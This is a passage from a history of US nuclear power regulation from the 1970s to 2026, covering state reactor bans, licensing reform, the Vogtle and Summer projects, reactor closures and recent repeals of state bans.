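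The most important of the three laws barred new plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of used reactor fuel. The fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years, and the federal government had nowhere to put it permanently. The law did not stop Diablo Canyon, which was already under construction, but in 1978 the commission relied on it to refuse San Diego Gas and Electric permission to start building the Sundesert plant near the Arizona border.

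Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear regulation to the federal government. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court did not. In April 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban on new plants in its decision in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n*.

The court relied on a division of authority that Congress had kept since 1954. The federal government alone regulates reactor safety, while the states decide economic questions, such as whether they need another power station, what kind to build, where to put it, and what customers pay. A ban meant to protect people from radiation would have intruded on federal authority. California said its purpose was economic, because a utility with nowhere to send its waste might face unpredictable costs or have to shut its reactor. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to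 look for a hidden motive. They noted that a state could stop new reactors anyway by refusing, on economic grounds, to certify that it needed them.

The utilities also argued that the ban conflicted with federal policy, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided to keep licensing reactors despite the waste problem. The court replied that a federal licence allows a utility to build but does not require it to, and that Congress had wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs". The justices also did not think the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which began the search for a disposal site, settled whether states should resume building. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should be able to ban new reactors for safety reasons too.

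A. Dan Tarlock, a law professor, approved of the result but criticized the court for giving so little guidance on when federal law overrides state law (Tarlock (1983)). The distinction between safety and economics is hard to apply to waste, since a leak is both a hazard and an expense. In practice, a state could protect its ban by giving an economic reason for it, so legislatures could now restrict reactors with some confidence that the courts would uphold the law.

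Reactions to the ruling differed sharply. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983), a legal survey, cites a New York Times article headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" and a Washington Post piece called "The Supreme Court's Nuclear Bomb". The Times headline was accurate for the 1980s, because utilities across the country had already stopped ordering reactors. The ban would matter if they wanted to order them again.

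California's ban could stay in force without anyone campaigning for it. The law has no expiry date, and the condition for lifting it depends on the federal government, so each delay to a permanent waste site extended the ban. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for that site, with a planned opening in 2003. By April 1989 Senator Johnston, a supporter of the industry, was saying the effort was in a shambles, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power See It Nearing a Point of No Return*.

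### Massachusetts and other states

Massachusetts voters adopted a stricter law by initiative in November 1982. Before a new reactor can be built there, the legislature must find, among other things, that a licensed site for high-level waste is operating and that the plant is the best way to meet the state's energy needs. Voters must then approve the plant in a statewide election. Utilities had already abandoned the last reactors planned for the state, so the law stopped no projects, and it did not affect Seabrook, just over the New Hampshire border.

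The table gives seven of the state laws in force by 1990 and what each requires before a new reactor can go ahead.

| State | Adopted | Condition for a new reactor |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1976 | State commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven means of waste disposal |
| Montana | 1978 | Voters approve the plant |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two thirds of each house of the legislature approve |
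| Connecticut | 1979 | State official finds that the federal government has approved a means of waste disposal |
| Oregon | 1980 | A federally licensed waste site exists, and voters approve the plant |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Legislature makes its findings, and voters approve the plant |
| Illinois | 1987 | The federal government has approved a means of waste disposal, or the legislature approves the plant |

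Kentucky, Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island, Vermont and Wisconsin also had restrictions by then, bringing the total to about thirteen states. Counts differ because some leave out states that require only a vote of the legislature.

Repealing a state ban is generally easier than meeting the condition it sets. California's legislature can repeal its ban with an ordinary bill. Legislatures in Massachusetts, Montana and Oregon can do the same, although voters adopted those laws and legislators might hesitate to overrule them. Hawaii put its restriction in the state constitution, so removing it would take an amendment that voters ratify. No state needed federal permission to repeal its law, and several have repealed theirs since 2016. The bans were therefore secure only while no one with influence in a state capital wanted a reactor badly enough to ask for repeal.

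### Fewer sites and no national law

When Seabrook opened in 1990, only a few unfinished reactors remained in the country, and opponents had no reason to expect new ones. Robert Backus, a lawyer for one of the groups that had fought the plant, told the Roanoke Times that the industry was "so much in defeat" that no utility was likely to order a reactor again. He thought the groups had been instrumental in the industry's collapse. His claim was stronger for Seabrook than for the country as a whole, where orders had collapsed before the Clamshell Alliance existed.

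William Berry, the chairman of Virginia Power, which ran four reactors, said in 1989 that he expected no utility to order another one that century. Manufacturers of nuclear parts were leaving the business, and universities were training fewer nuclear engineers. In a January 1989 poll, only a third of Americans supported building more plants, though a majority still accepted those already running.

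Groups near working reactors still had safety and waste to argue about, but a family that had spent ten years fighting Shoreham had no similar plant to fight next. The state laws stayed in force after such people stopped attending meetings.

Opponents won no comparable national law. Congress had rejected a six-month moratorium in 1979 and refused in 1987 to save the evacuation veto. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rewrite the federal rules that had slowed reactor licensing, as it had just done for Shoreham and Seabrook. A utility in Georgia or South Carolina that wanted a new reactor in 1990 needed federal licences, its regulators' consent and a way to pay for it, but it faced no ban.

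## Licensing reform and the failed reactor revival, 1990–2017

The delays at Shoreham and Seabrook alarmed utility directors across the country. A company could spend ten years and several billion dollars on a reactor, then face a second round of public hearings before running it. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eliminated most of that second round, and Congress confirmed the change in 1992. In 2005 Congress offered to cover part of the financial risk of new reactors. A few groups with paid staff fought these changes without mass protests to support them, and they mostly lost. Utilities then applied to build 28 reactors and completed two of them.

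### The combined licence

The commission spent most of the 1980s asking Congress to merge the construction permit and the operating licence. When Congress did not act, the commission made the change itself by rule in April 1989, the month it licensed Shoreham. The rule created the combined licence, a single federal approval for both construction and operation. Judge David Sentelle of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explained how it works in *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

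The commission wanted to settle as many questions as possible before construction began. Designing reactors during construction had also made nearly every plant different, so the lessons from one were hard to apply to the next. Under the new rule, a manufacturer can have a standard design certified for 15 years and sell it to any number of utilities. A utility can also get a site approved up to 20 years ahead. It then applies for the combined licence with a far more complete design than the old construction permit required.

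Opponents can demand a hearing on the combined licence, but they cannot use it to reopen a certified design or an approved site. The licence lists "acceptance criteria", the tests and inspections the finished plant has to pass. After construction, opponents get a formal hearing only if they first show evidence that the plant fails one of those tests. If they have new information, such as reports of an accident at a similar reactor, they can petition the commission to change the licence, and the commission decides whether to hold a hearing.

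Opponents therefore lost the hearing that had given them the most leverage, because it came when a utility had already spent its money and was paying interest on a plant that earned nothing. Karl Grossman, a journalism professor who opposes nuclear power, writes in *As If a Runaway Train, the Nuclear Juggernaut Rolls on* that engineers and builders came forward at this second hearing to testify about faults they had seen during construction. Nobody can give that testimony before construction starts. The commission's case for the change was also reasonable, since opponents could still raise every known issue once, while a design could be fixed on paper without tearing out concrete.

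The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), the clearing house for local opponents, sued with other groups. In 1990 a three-judge panel agreed that the law required a hearing on important new safety information. The full court reversed that part of the ruling in 1992. The majority reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing but does not say what it must cover, so the commission could rely on questions it had already settled. Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had distorted the statute. She also called the case moot for practical purposes, because both houses of Congress had by then approved the change, and she thought Congress should make it rather than "a frustrated agency".

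### The votes of 1992

Congress passed the licensing change as part of an energy bill that also covered oil, electricity markets and appliance standards. Opponents asked for a compromise that would keep a single licence rather than restore the old system, but guarantee a hearing if significant new safety questions arose during construction.

They won that language in the House Interior Committee, which had also approved Edward Markey's licensing ban in 1979. The committee's chairman, George Miller of California, wrote the safeguard into the bill, and members on both sides expected a close floor vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Debates Controversial Energy Bill* (1992). President George H. W. Bush threatened to veto the bill unless Congress removed the safeguard, which the White House said would effectively rule out new plants by adding delay without adding safety. The House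 then replaced Miller's wording with the Senate's text by a vote of 254 to 160.

The table shows the three votes on nuclear safeguards that year. The dates and counts come from three 1992 pages of the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard: *Public Hearing for Nuclear Reactors*, an entry on an independent safety board, and *Nuclear Safety*. The shares are calculated from the votes cast.

| Date | Chamber | What opponents wanted | For | Against | Share in favour |
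|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 1992 | Senate | A hearing on significant new safety issues after construction | 43 | 52 | 45% |
| 19 February 1992 | Senate | An independent board to investigate nuclear accidents | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 20 May 1992 | House | Miller's hearing on significant new safety information | 160 | 254 | 39% |

In 1979, in the months after tens of thousands of people marched in Washington, proposals to delay plants won 35 to 38 percent of the vote in Congress. Opponents did about as well in 1992 without any marches. The comparison is rough because they were asking for less in 1992, but it suggests that the marches had won few votes in Congress and that opponents lost few when the crowds disappeared.

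The people lobbying against one-step licensing in 1992 worked for national organizations. Scott Denman of the Safe Energy Communication Council, an environmental watchdog group, told the Los Angeles Times that the public opposed it but that the industry's campaign money had "a PAC-size chokehold on Congress" (*Bush Nuclear Proposal Prevails in House* (1992)). Some private citizens protested too. In June 1991 the commission answered a constituent's letter to Senator Phil Gramm of Texas by explaining that the new process was "not strictly a one-step licensing" procedure (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991)). The industry cared much more. *House passes energy bill with one-step plant licensing*, in the trade magazine Nuclear News, reported that utilities no longer wanted to take on a plant that might face a second full hearing, and that the House's final vote was 381 to 37.

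By the time the Energy Policy Act came back to the Senate in October, the licensing change was no longer in dispute. Nevada's senators filibustered over looser radiation standards for the waste site at Yucca Mountain, and lost 84 to 8. The Los Angeles Times' *Landmark Bill on Energy OKd* (1992) reported that environmental groups had withdrawn their support, but over offshore drilling and conservation. Bennett Johnston, the bill's chief sponsor, had fought the evacuation rule in 1979. Bush signed the bill later that month.

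No utility applied for a combined licence for almost fifteen years, which is strong evidence that the second hearing had not been the main obstacle. Gas turbines were cheaper and quicker to build, and utilities could install them in small units. Gas plants made up more than 90 percent of the generating capacity added in the United States from 1998 to 2004, according to Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?*, an article from about 2011 by Charles Ebinger, who described himself as a nuclear advocate.

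### Longer lives for old reactors

Bill Moyer had expected nuclear power to end as reactors' licences expired early in the new century. But federal licences ran for 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could extend them by 20 more. In March 2000 it granted the first extension to Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the plant whose opponents had won the 1971 environmental ruling. By 2011 at least half of the country's 104 reactors had received extensions.

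Owners had good reason to seek licence renewals. Their reactors had run at about 55 percent of capacity around the time of Three Mile Island and now ran at more than 90 percent, and owners had paid off much of the construction cost of most of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limited renewal hearings mainly to ageing equipment and site-specific environmental questions. Local groups still contested some renewals. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group in Massachusetts, helped stretch the review of the Pilgrim plant to six years, but the commission renewed that licence as well in 2012.

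The commission also made hearings less like trials. In 2001 it proposed informal proceedings in which opponents could no longer demand the other side's documents. Public Citizen (2001), the group founded by Ralph Nader, objected that the public could no longer contest an application properly under such rules. The commission adopted a version of the change in 2004, and a federal appeals court upheld it.

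### The 2005 Act and the applications

Interest in new reactors returned in the early 2000s. Natural gas had become expensive, electricity use was rising, and politicians worried about climate change saw reactors as a source of power that emitted no carbon dioxide. Lenders were still wary after their experience with reactors in the 1980s, so Congress tried to reduce their risk in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which passed the House by 275 to 156 and the Senate by 74 to 26.

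The Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered three kinds of help. The government could guarantee loans for up to 80 percent of a plant's cost, so taxpayers would repay the lenders if the owner defaulted. The first 6,000 megawatts of new reactors could earn a tax credit of 1.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated in their first eight years. The government would also cover some of the losses if regulators or lawsuits held up a finished plant, up to $500 million each for the first two reactors and $250 million each for the next four. Delays of this kind had bankrupted Seabrook's main owner.

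Utilities responded quickly, filing seventeen applications for combined licences with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the fifteen months after July 2007 and one more in 2009. The table counts all eighteen by outcome, using the commission's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*, and leaves out two unrelated later applications.

| Outcome | Applications | Reactors | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
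| Licensed and now running | 1 | 2 | Vogtle |
| Licensed, abandoned during construction | 1 | 2 | V.C. Summer |
| Licensed, construction never started | 6 | 10 | Fermi, Lee, Levy, North Anna, South Texas, Turkey Point |
| Application suspended | 2 | 4 | Comanche Peak, Shearon Harris |
| Application withdrawn | 8 | 10 | Bell Bend, Bellefonte, Callaway, Calvert Cliffs, Grand Gulf, Nine Mile Point, River Bend, Victoria County |
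| Total | 18 | 28 | |

Other tallies exceed 30 because they include reactors that companies announced but never applied to license. One further reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in these years. The Tennessee Valley Authority had begun it during the first boom and finished it under the old two-step licensing process. It received its operating licence in October 2015.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused none of the eighteen applications outright, and it licensed 14 of the 28 reactors they covered. Ten of those 14 never went beyond licensing. Duke Energy received a licence for its Lee plant in South Carolina in December 2016 and cancelled the project nine months later. The commission terminated the licences for the Levy plant in Florida and the South Texas plant in 2018 at their owners' request, according to its *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*.

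### The musicians and the loan guarantees

The loan guarantees gave the remaining opponents something to organize around. In 2007 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico put a sentence into the Senate's energy bill that would have let the Energy Department guarantee reactor loans without Congress setting a limit. The industry hoped for $25 billion in 2008 and another $25 billion in 2009. Few people noticed the provision until The New York Times reported it on its front page on 31 July.

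Bonnie Raitt, Jackson Browne and Graham Nash, who had helped stage the 1979 concerts at Madison Square Garden, then set up a website, NukeFree.org, and recorded a music video. Raitt told CBS News that their petition had collected 120,000 signatures in a week (*Bonnie Raitt Raising Anti-Nuke Voice*). They took it to Washington on 23 October with Markey and John Hall, a musician who had helped organize the concerts and was now a congressman. Nine national groups joined them, including NIRS, Public Citizen, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club. The Union of Concerned Scientists ran its own petition, and the libertarian Cato Institute also opposed the subsidy.

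The opposition of 2007 drew on much the same people and organizations as that of 1979, and an industry spokesman said the musicians involved seemed to have arrived in a time capsule. But it asked much less of its supporters, who signed a form instead of travelling to a rally, while the groups' staff did the lobbying.

In The Daily Illini's *Rockers reprise anti-nuke message as Congress considers new energy bill* (2007), Nash says, "Thirty years ago, we felt that this monster was dead." The remark sounds like support for the idea that the movement won and then disbanded, but he can't have felt that way in 1977, two years before he helped put on the concerts. He was more likely remembering the 1980s, when the absence of new orders made the question seem closed.

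The campaign won part of what it wanted. Congressional leaders took the guarantees out of the energy bill. Domenici failed to attach them to a farm bill, but that December he got them into the government's annual spending bill, with a limit of $18.5 billion for reactors. Harvey Wasserman, who edited the campaign's website, called this a "partial and tentative" victory in Common Dreams' *Anti-Nuclear Renaissance* (2008). A 2011 appeal on the same site described a grassroots movement defeating a $50 billion package and omitted the $18.5 billion (Common Dreams (2011)). The 2008 account is more accurate, because opponents had turned an open-ended commitment into a limited one.

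The $18.5 billion limit mattered less than either side expected. President Obama, who promised to restart the industry, asked Congress for another $36 billion to raise the total to $54.5 billion. Congress never granted the increase, though Ebinger writes as though it already had. Only one of the eighteen projects, Vogtle, received a guarantee, and $10 billion of the original amount was still available when its first loans were settled.

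### In the licensing cases

A few groups also kept contesting individual licences. Their clearest success was at Calvert Cliffs, where a joint venture between Constellation Energy and the French state utility EDF wanted to build a third reactor. NIRS, Public Citizen, Beyond Nuclear and a local group argued that the law bars foreign companies from owning an American reactor, and in August 2012 a licensing board agreed and denied the licence. The project had become wholly French-owned two years earlier, when Constellation left, complaining that the government wanted a fee of about $880 million for the loan guarantee.

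Four states and several environmental groups sued to challenge the commission's assumption that used fuel could stay safely at reactor sites until a permanent repository opened. The same appeals court that had upheld the combined licence ruled for them in June 2012. The commission then stopped making final decisions on new licences and renewals for about two years while it rewrote its analysis. The halt delayed no construction because the commission had already licensed Vogtle and Summer, the only plants whose owners were ready to build.

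The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused reactor licensing after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and again after a court ruling in 2012. Neither pause had much effect on how many reactors the country ended up with, since crews kept building during the first and few reactors were under construction during the second.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A CBS News poll that month found that 43 percent of Americans favoured building new plants, down from 57 percent in 2008, and 50 percent were against. The figures resembled those of April 1979, but the drop was shorter-lived this time. A Gallup poll a year later found a majority in favour of nuclear energy again.

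No large protest followed the Fukushima accident in the United States. In May 2011 Bonnie Raitt, Jackson Browne and Graham Nash posted an appeal asking people to telephone their senators about the loan guarantees for new reactors (Beyond Nuclear's *Bonnie Raitt, Jackson Browne, and Graham Nash call on citizens* (2011)), and they played a benefit concert that summer. In Germany, more than 200,000 people marched two weeks after the accident, and the government soon shut eight reactors permanently.

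Distance may explain why American protest was small after Chernobyl in 1986, but it cannot explain why Germans marched after Fukushima in 2011 and Americans did not, because Fukushima is slightly nearer to California than to Berlin. Germany still had a Green party with seats in parliament and a mass anti-nuclear movement, which had marched the year before against a plan to run reactors for longer. American opponents had websites, lawyers and mailing lists but no comparable movement. This supports the view that Americans had lost the means of turning alarm into protest.

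After the Fukushima accident, the commission ordered changes at existing reactors, such as extra backup equipment, but did not stop licensing. It licensed Vogtle in February 2012 by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against, saying he could not support the licence "as if Fukushima had never happened". Groups opposed to Vogtle sued on similar grounds and lost.

Fukushima probably ended one project, the South Texas expansion. Tokyo Electric, which owned the damaged plant, had agreed to invest in the expansion. NRG Energy, the main American partner, stopped funding it five weeks after the accident.

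### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

On 28 March 2008, Georgia Power and its partners applied to add two reactors to the Vogtle plant, and that April they signed a contract with Westinghouse and a construction company. The contract was the first US reactor order in thirty years and the first since 1973 that led to a working plant. SCE&G, a South Carolina utility, had applied a day earlier to build two identical reactors at V.C. Summer with the state-owned power company Santee Cooper, and signed its own contract in May.

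Both projects had combined licences, a standard design (the AP1000) and low interest rates, advantages that reactor builders of the 1970s lacked. State laws also let the utilities charge customers for financing costs during construction, which New Hampshire had forbidden at Seabrook. Westinghouse said crews could finish an AP1000 within five years of approval.

Construction went badly anyway. The design called for large modules built in a factory and joined at the site, and many arrived late or with defects. Westinghouse had also not finished the detailed engineering when work began, so the utilities repeatedly had to ask the commission to change the licence. The combined licence was supposed to end the practice of designing a plant while building it. It moved the public argument to the start of the process but did not ensure that the detailed design was finished before construction.

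A 2009 rule required new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, so Westinghouse had to redesign the building that shields the reactor. Critics of regulation can point to this rule, which explains some of the early delay but hardly the years of trouble with modules, contractors and inexperienced suppliers. Half of a project's difficulty may have been that almost nobody in the country had built a reactor for a generation. Utility executives had warned about this loss of experience in 1989.

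In 2015 Westinghouse took over the construction work at both sites and agreed to bear most further overruns. Like manufacturers of fixed-price reactors in the 1960s, it lost money, but on a larger scale. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

The owners of the two plants then had to decide whether to continue at their own expense. Those of V.C. Summer gave up on 31 July 2017, after spending about $9 billion. Their estimate for finishing had risen to more than $20 billion, about double the original figure. SCE&G had raised its rates nine times to pay for the reactors, and state law allowed it to keep charging customers for an abandoned plant. This made it easier to abandon the project, whereas New Hampshire's law had pushed Seabrook's owner to finish. The chief executive of SCE&G's parent company later pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading people about the project's progress.

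Georgia's utility commission voted unanimously in December 2017 to continue building two new reactors at the Vogtle plant. The third reactor at Vogtle began commercial operation in July 2023 and the fourth in April 2024, about seven years late. The project cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. The federal government had by then guaranteed $12 billion of the owners' loans.

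### Why so few were built

Falling natural gas prices did the most immediate damage to the revival. Gas averaged nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008, when companies filed most of their reactor applications. Drillers then learned to extract gas from shale, and by 2012 the average was under $3. A company selling power in a competitive market could not recover the cost of a reactor when plants burning cheap gas set the price of electricity. Exelon, which owned more reactors than any other American company, cited low gas prices when it withdrew its Victoria County application in 2012. Ebinger reported that two industry leaders saw no reason to build reactors for at least a decade.

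Demand also failed to grow. The forecast in Ebinger's article was that electricity use would rise by 1.4 percent a year until 2035, which would require about 150 new reactors if reactors alone met the growth. Utilities sold no more electricity in 2017 than in 2007. Planners had also overestimated growth in demand, on a larger scale, in the early 1970s.

Construction costs were the problem at Vogtle and Summer, where utilities with captive customers went ahead despite gas prices and electricity demand. There were no sit-ins at the gates, and neither a second hearing nor an evacuation dispute delayed construction. Vogtle still cost more than twice its original estimate, and the new Summer reactors never opened. NIRS could fairly write in *No New Nukes!* (2014) that new reactors had turned out to be "exactly what its opponents have always stated: an incredibly expensive proposition".

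Supporters of nuclear power reply that licensing was too slow. It took almost four years to license Vogtle and nearly nine to license Turkey Point in Florida, and gas was no longer expensive by the time most utilities had permission to start. If licences had taken a year, more companies might have committed to new reactors in 2008, though judging by Summer, several of them would probably have regretted it.

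Laws from the 1970s also had an effect in places where hardly anyone was still campaigning. Missouri voters had banned charges for unfinished power plants in 1976. In 2009 the utility AmerenUE asked the legislature to lift the ban so that it could afford a second reactor at Callaway, and it suspended the project when the legislature did not. Consumer groups and large industrial customers did most of the lobbying against the change. None of the eighteen applications was for a site in a state that restricted new reactors. Exelon was based in Illinois, which had such a law, but applied in Texas. Cheap land and growing demand could also explain that choice, so the state restrictions may have prevented a few proposals or none.

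Opponents lost their right to a second licensing hearing in 1992 and could not stop the subsidies in 2005. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was willing to license reactors almost anywhere a utility asked to build one. If natural gas prices had stayed at their 2008 level and Westinghouse had built the AP1000 on budget, the remaining anti-nuclear groups could have delayed some of the 28 proposed reactors but could not have stopped most of them.

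## Plant closures and the repeal of state bans, 2013–2026

While the revival of reactor construction was failing, owners began to close working reactors. They shut 13 between 2013 and 2022, and nuclear power seemed to be ending by attrition, as Bill Moyer had predicted in 1987. But then California kept Diablo Canyon open, several states repealed their bans on new reactors, and Congress almost unanimously passed a law to speed up licensing. Few of the people who had built the movement were still organized to object, and those who were could no longer attract large crowds.

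### Why owners closed thirteen reactors

| Plant | Closed | Owner's main difficulty | Part played by opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal River, Florida | 2013 | Cracked containment building | Little |
| Kewaunee, Wisconsin | 2013 | Low electricity prices | Little |
| San Onofre, California (2 reactors) | 2013 | Faulty new steam generators | Won a ruling that made a restart slower |
| Vermont Yankee | 2014 | Low electricity prices | State tried to close it and lost in court |
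| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | 2016 | High costs at a small plant | Little |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 2018 | Low prices, cost of new cooling towers | State pressed for the towers |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 2019 | Low prices, cost of repairs | Long local campaign |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Low prices, no state subsidy | Little by then |
| Indian Point, New York (2 reactors) | 2020–21 | Low prices, long licensing dispute | Negotiated the closure |
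| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | Main customer ended its contract, then storm damage | Little |
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | Contract for its power was expiring | Long local campaign |

Most of these plants sold their electricity in competitive markets, where cheap shale gas had pushed prices down. Plants with one small reactor were in the worst position because they needed nearly as many guards and engineers as large plants but had less electricity to sell. Kewaunee is the clearest example. Federal regulators had renewed its licence until 2033 and no strong campaign opposed it, but its owner could not find a buyer.

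Vermont Yankee is the plant closure that activists most often claim credit for. In February 2010, after a radioactive leak at the plant and false statements by its owner, Entergy, about underground pipes there, the Vermont Senate voted 26 to 4 against letting it run past 2012. Entergy had its federal licence renewed in 2011 and sued the state. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for the company because the legislative record showed that Vermont's lawmakers had acted out of concern about radiation safety, which only the federal government may regulate. In 1983 the Supreme Court had declined to look for a hidden motive behind California's ban, but Vermont's legislators had discussed theirs openly. Less than two weeks after winning, Entergy announced that it would close the plant anyway, citing low gas prices and high costs.

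Entergy had no legal reason to close the plant, so low natural gas prices look decisive. Opponents may also have contributed, because Vermont's utilities did not sign a new contract for the plant's power during the dispute, which left Entergy selling at market prices when they were lowest.

Activists and the state had more influence at Indian Point, north of New York City. New York had refused the plant a water permit in 2010 and raised many objections to its licence renewal. Riverkeeper, a group that campaigns to protect the Hudson, fought it too. In January 2017 Entergy agreed with both to close the reactors by 2021, and the state dropped its objections. Entergy again blamed gas prices. Reactors upstate faced the same cheap gas but stayed open with large subsidies that Governor Andrew Cuomo, the son of the governor who had closed Shoreham, arranged in 2016. But he wanted Indian Point closed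 because it was so near the city. After the closure, gas plants replaced most of its output.

The two reactors at San Onofre had been idle since January 2012 because tubes in their new steam generators were wearing out. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the operator needed a licence amendment, with a hearing, before it could restart one of them at reduced power. A licensing board agreed in May 2013, and the operator closed the plant the next month. Opponents can therefore reasonably claim some credit for closing four of the thirteen reactors, two at San Onofre and two at Indian Point. Both plants were already in trouble, and opponents used legal challenges to help close them.

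The closures stopped after governments began paying owners to keep their reactors running. Illinois, New Jersey and Connecticut joined New York in supporting their reactors. Congress set aside $6 billion for struggling plants in 2021 and created a tax credit for existing reactors in 2022. No American power reactor has closed since Palisades.

### California changes its mind about Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric announced in June 2016 that it would close Diablo Canyon when its federal licences expired in 2024 and 2025. It had negotiated the plan with unions and several environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council. David Brower founded Friends of the Earth in 1969 after leaving the Sierra Club, whose board had accepted the Diablo Canyon site over his objections.

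Cheap gas explains less of the decision to close Diablo Canyon than it does of the closure in Vermont, because California regulators let Pacific Gas and Electric recover its costs from customers. The company said it expected to need much less of the plant's output as solar power grew and as towns set up their own agencies to buy electricity. It also needed state approvals to keep using the coast, and a state rule against drawing in sea water for cooling could have required very expensive changes. The rule and the need for approvals came from California's environmental policy, which the company's opponents had helped to shape over decades. Those opponents contributed more to this closure than to any other agreed in these years.

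The 2016 agreement to close California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant did not last. In August 2020 the state's grid operator ordered rolling blackouts during a heat wave, and officials began to doubt that new solar plants and batteries would be ready in time to replace the plant. In 2021 researchers at Stanford and MIT estimated that keeping it open for ten more years would reduce both emissions and costs. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had supported the closure in 2016, asked the legislature in August 2022 to allow five more years of operation and to lend the plant's owner, PG&E, up to $1.4 billion.

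The legislature received the bill in the last days of its session and passed it by 67 to 3 in the Assembly and 31 to 1 in the Senate. Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Environment California objected that the state was breaking a settlement that had taken years to negotiate. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, who had contested the plant's licence since 1973, also objected, again citing the earthquake fault. In 2023 Friends of the Earth sued to hold the company to its 2016 promise, and a judge dismissed the case.

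By the time California cancelled the closure of Diablo Canyon, the plant's supporters had organized. Two employees had founded Mothers for Nuclear in 2016, and other small groups of younger people campaigned for the plant on climate grounds. The cancellation drew no protest comparable to the 1981 blockade of the plant.

### Environmental groups and public opinion

Climate change divided the organizations that had once opposed reactors together. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was known for criticizing reactor safety, published *The Nuclear Power Dilemma* in November 2018. The group calculated that more than a third of the country's nuclear plants were unprofitable or due to close, and that early closures could raise the power industry's carbon emissions by 4 to 6 percent by 2035. It recommended a price on carbon, or temporary support for plants that met high safety standards. The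 group was defending only existing plants, and it went on criticizing the industry's safety record and most of its plans for new designs, although people often describe its position as a conversion to nuclear power.

The Natural Resources Defense Council accepted that existing reactors avoided emissions, but it preferred to replace them in a planned way, as the Diablo Canyon agreement would have done. The Sierra Club and Greenpeace remained opposed to nuclear power. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes the Sierra Club's current policy, which rejects new reactors "pending resolution of the significant safety problems inherent in reactor operation" and of the problems of waste and weapons. That is close to the moratorium the club asked for in 1974. Hardly any large group began campaigning for new reactors, but the opposition was no longer as united as it had been in the 1970s, and legislators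 who voted for nuclear power no longer had to fear every environmental organization at once.

Public support for nuclear energy rose from 44 percent in March 2016 to 61 percent in March 2025, according to Gallup. The 2016 survey was the first to find a majority opposed, at 54 percent, since Gallup began asking the question in 1994. The Pew Research Center, which asks specifically about building more plants, found that support rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats, but Pew found a narrow majority of Democrats in favour too.

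Support had been at least as high in 1977, when utilities ordered hardly any reactors. Public support makes it easier for a legislature to repeal a ban, but a utility still has to finance a new reactor.

### The states that repealed their bans

By the end of the 1980s about thirteen states had restricted new reactors, and West Virginia and Minnesota added bans in the 1990s. No state repealed one until 2016. The table lists the changes since then and gives the final votes where the legislature voted on the restriction or on a bill containing it.

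| State | Year | Change | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Repealed | Voice vote | 23–9 |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Repealed | 65–28 | 27–8 |
| Montana | 2021 | Voters' approval no longer required | – | – |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Repealed | 76–16 | 24–7 |
| Connecticut | 2022 | Exemption for the site of the Millstone plant | – | – |
| Illinois | 2023 | Reactors of up to 300 megawatts allowed from 2026 | 98–8 | 44–7 |
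| Connecticut | 2025 | Towns may volunteer to host advanced reactors | – | – |
| Illinois | 2025–26 | Ban on large reactors repealed | 70–37 | 37–22 |

The first states to repeal their bans had Republican legislatures, and several of them mined coal. Their lawmakers wanted to keep every kind of power station available and expected no reactor soon. Illinois is better evidence of the movement's decline, because it had more operating reactors than any other state and Democrats controlled its government. Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a first repeal in August 2023 as too broad and signed a version limited to small reactors that December. The Illinois chapter of the Sierra Club opposed the change, as did the Nuclear Energy Information Service, a Chicago group founded in 1981. Of the 157 legislators who voted, 15 sided with them.

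The 2025 repeal was one part of a large energy bill, and most of the no votes came from Republicans who objected to the cost of the bill's support for batteries and renewable power. The closer vote therefore does not show that opposition to nuclear power had revived.

Connecticut moved more cautiously, with a 2025 law that requires local approval. The state also authorized $5 million in bonds for planning, technical studies and public meetings in towns that want to consider a reactor (NEPM's *CT to co-host regional nuclear summit* (2026)). Restrictions remain in other states, including California, Oregon, Hawaii, Minnesota and Maine.

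The old state bans lasted for decades because nobody with influence wanted them repealed, and repeal was easy once someone did. The waste site that the bans required before new reactors could be built never opened, so legislators removed the requirement.

### Massachusetts and the New England governors

The Massachusetts law of 1982, known as Chapter 503, is one of the strictest state bans left because it requires both a working waste site and a statewide vote. In May 2025, Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, proposed repealing it in an energy affordability bill.

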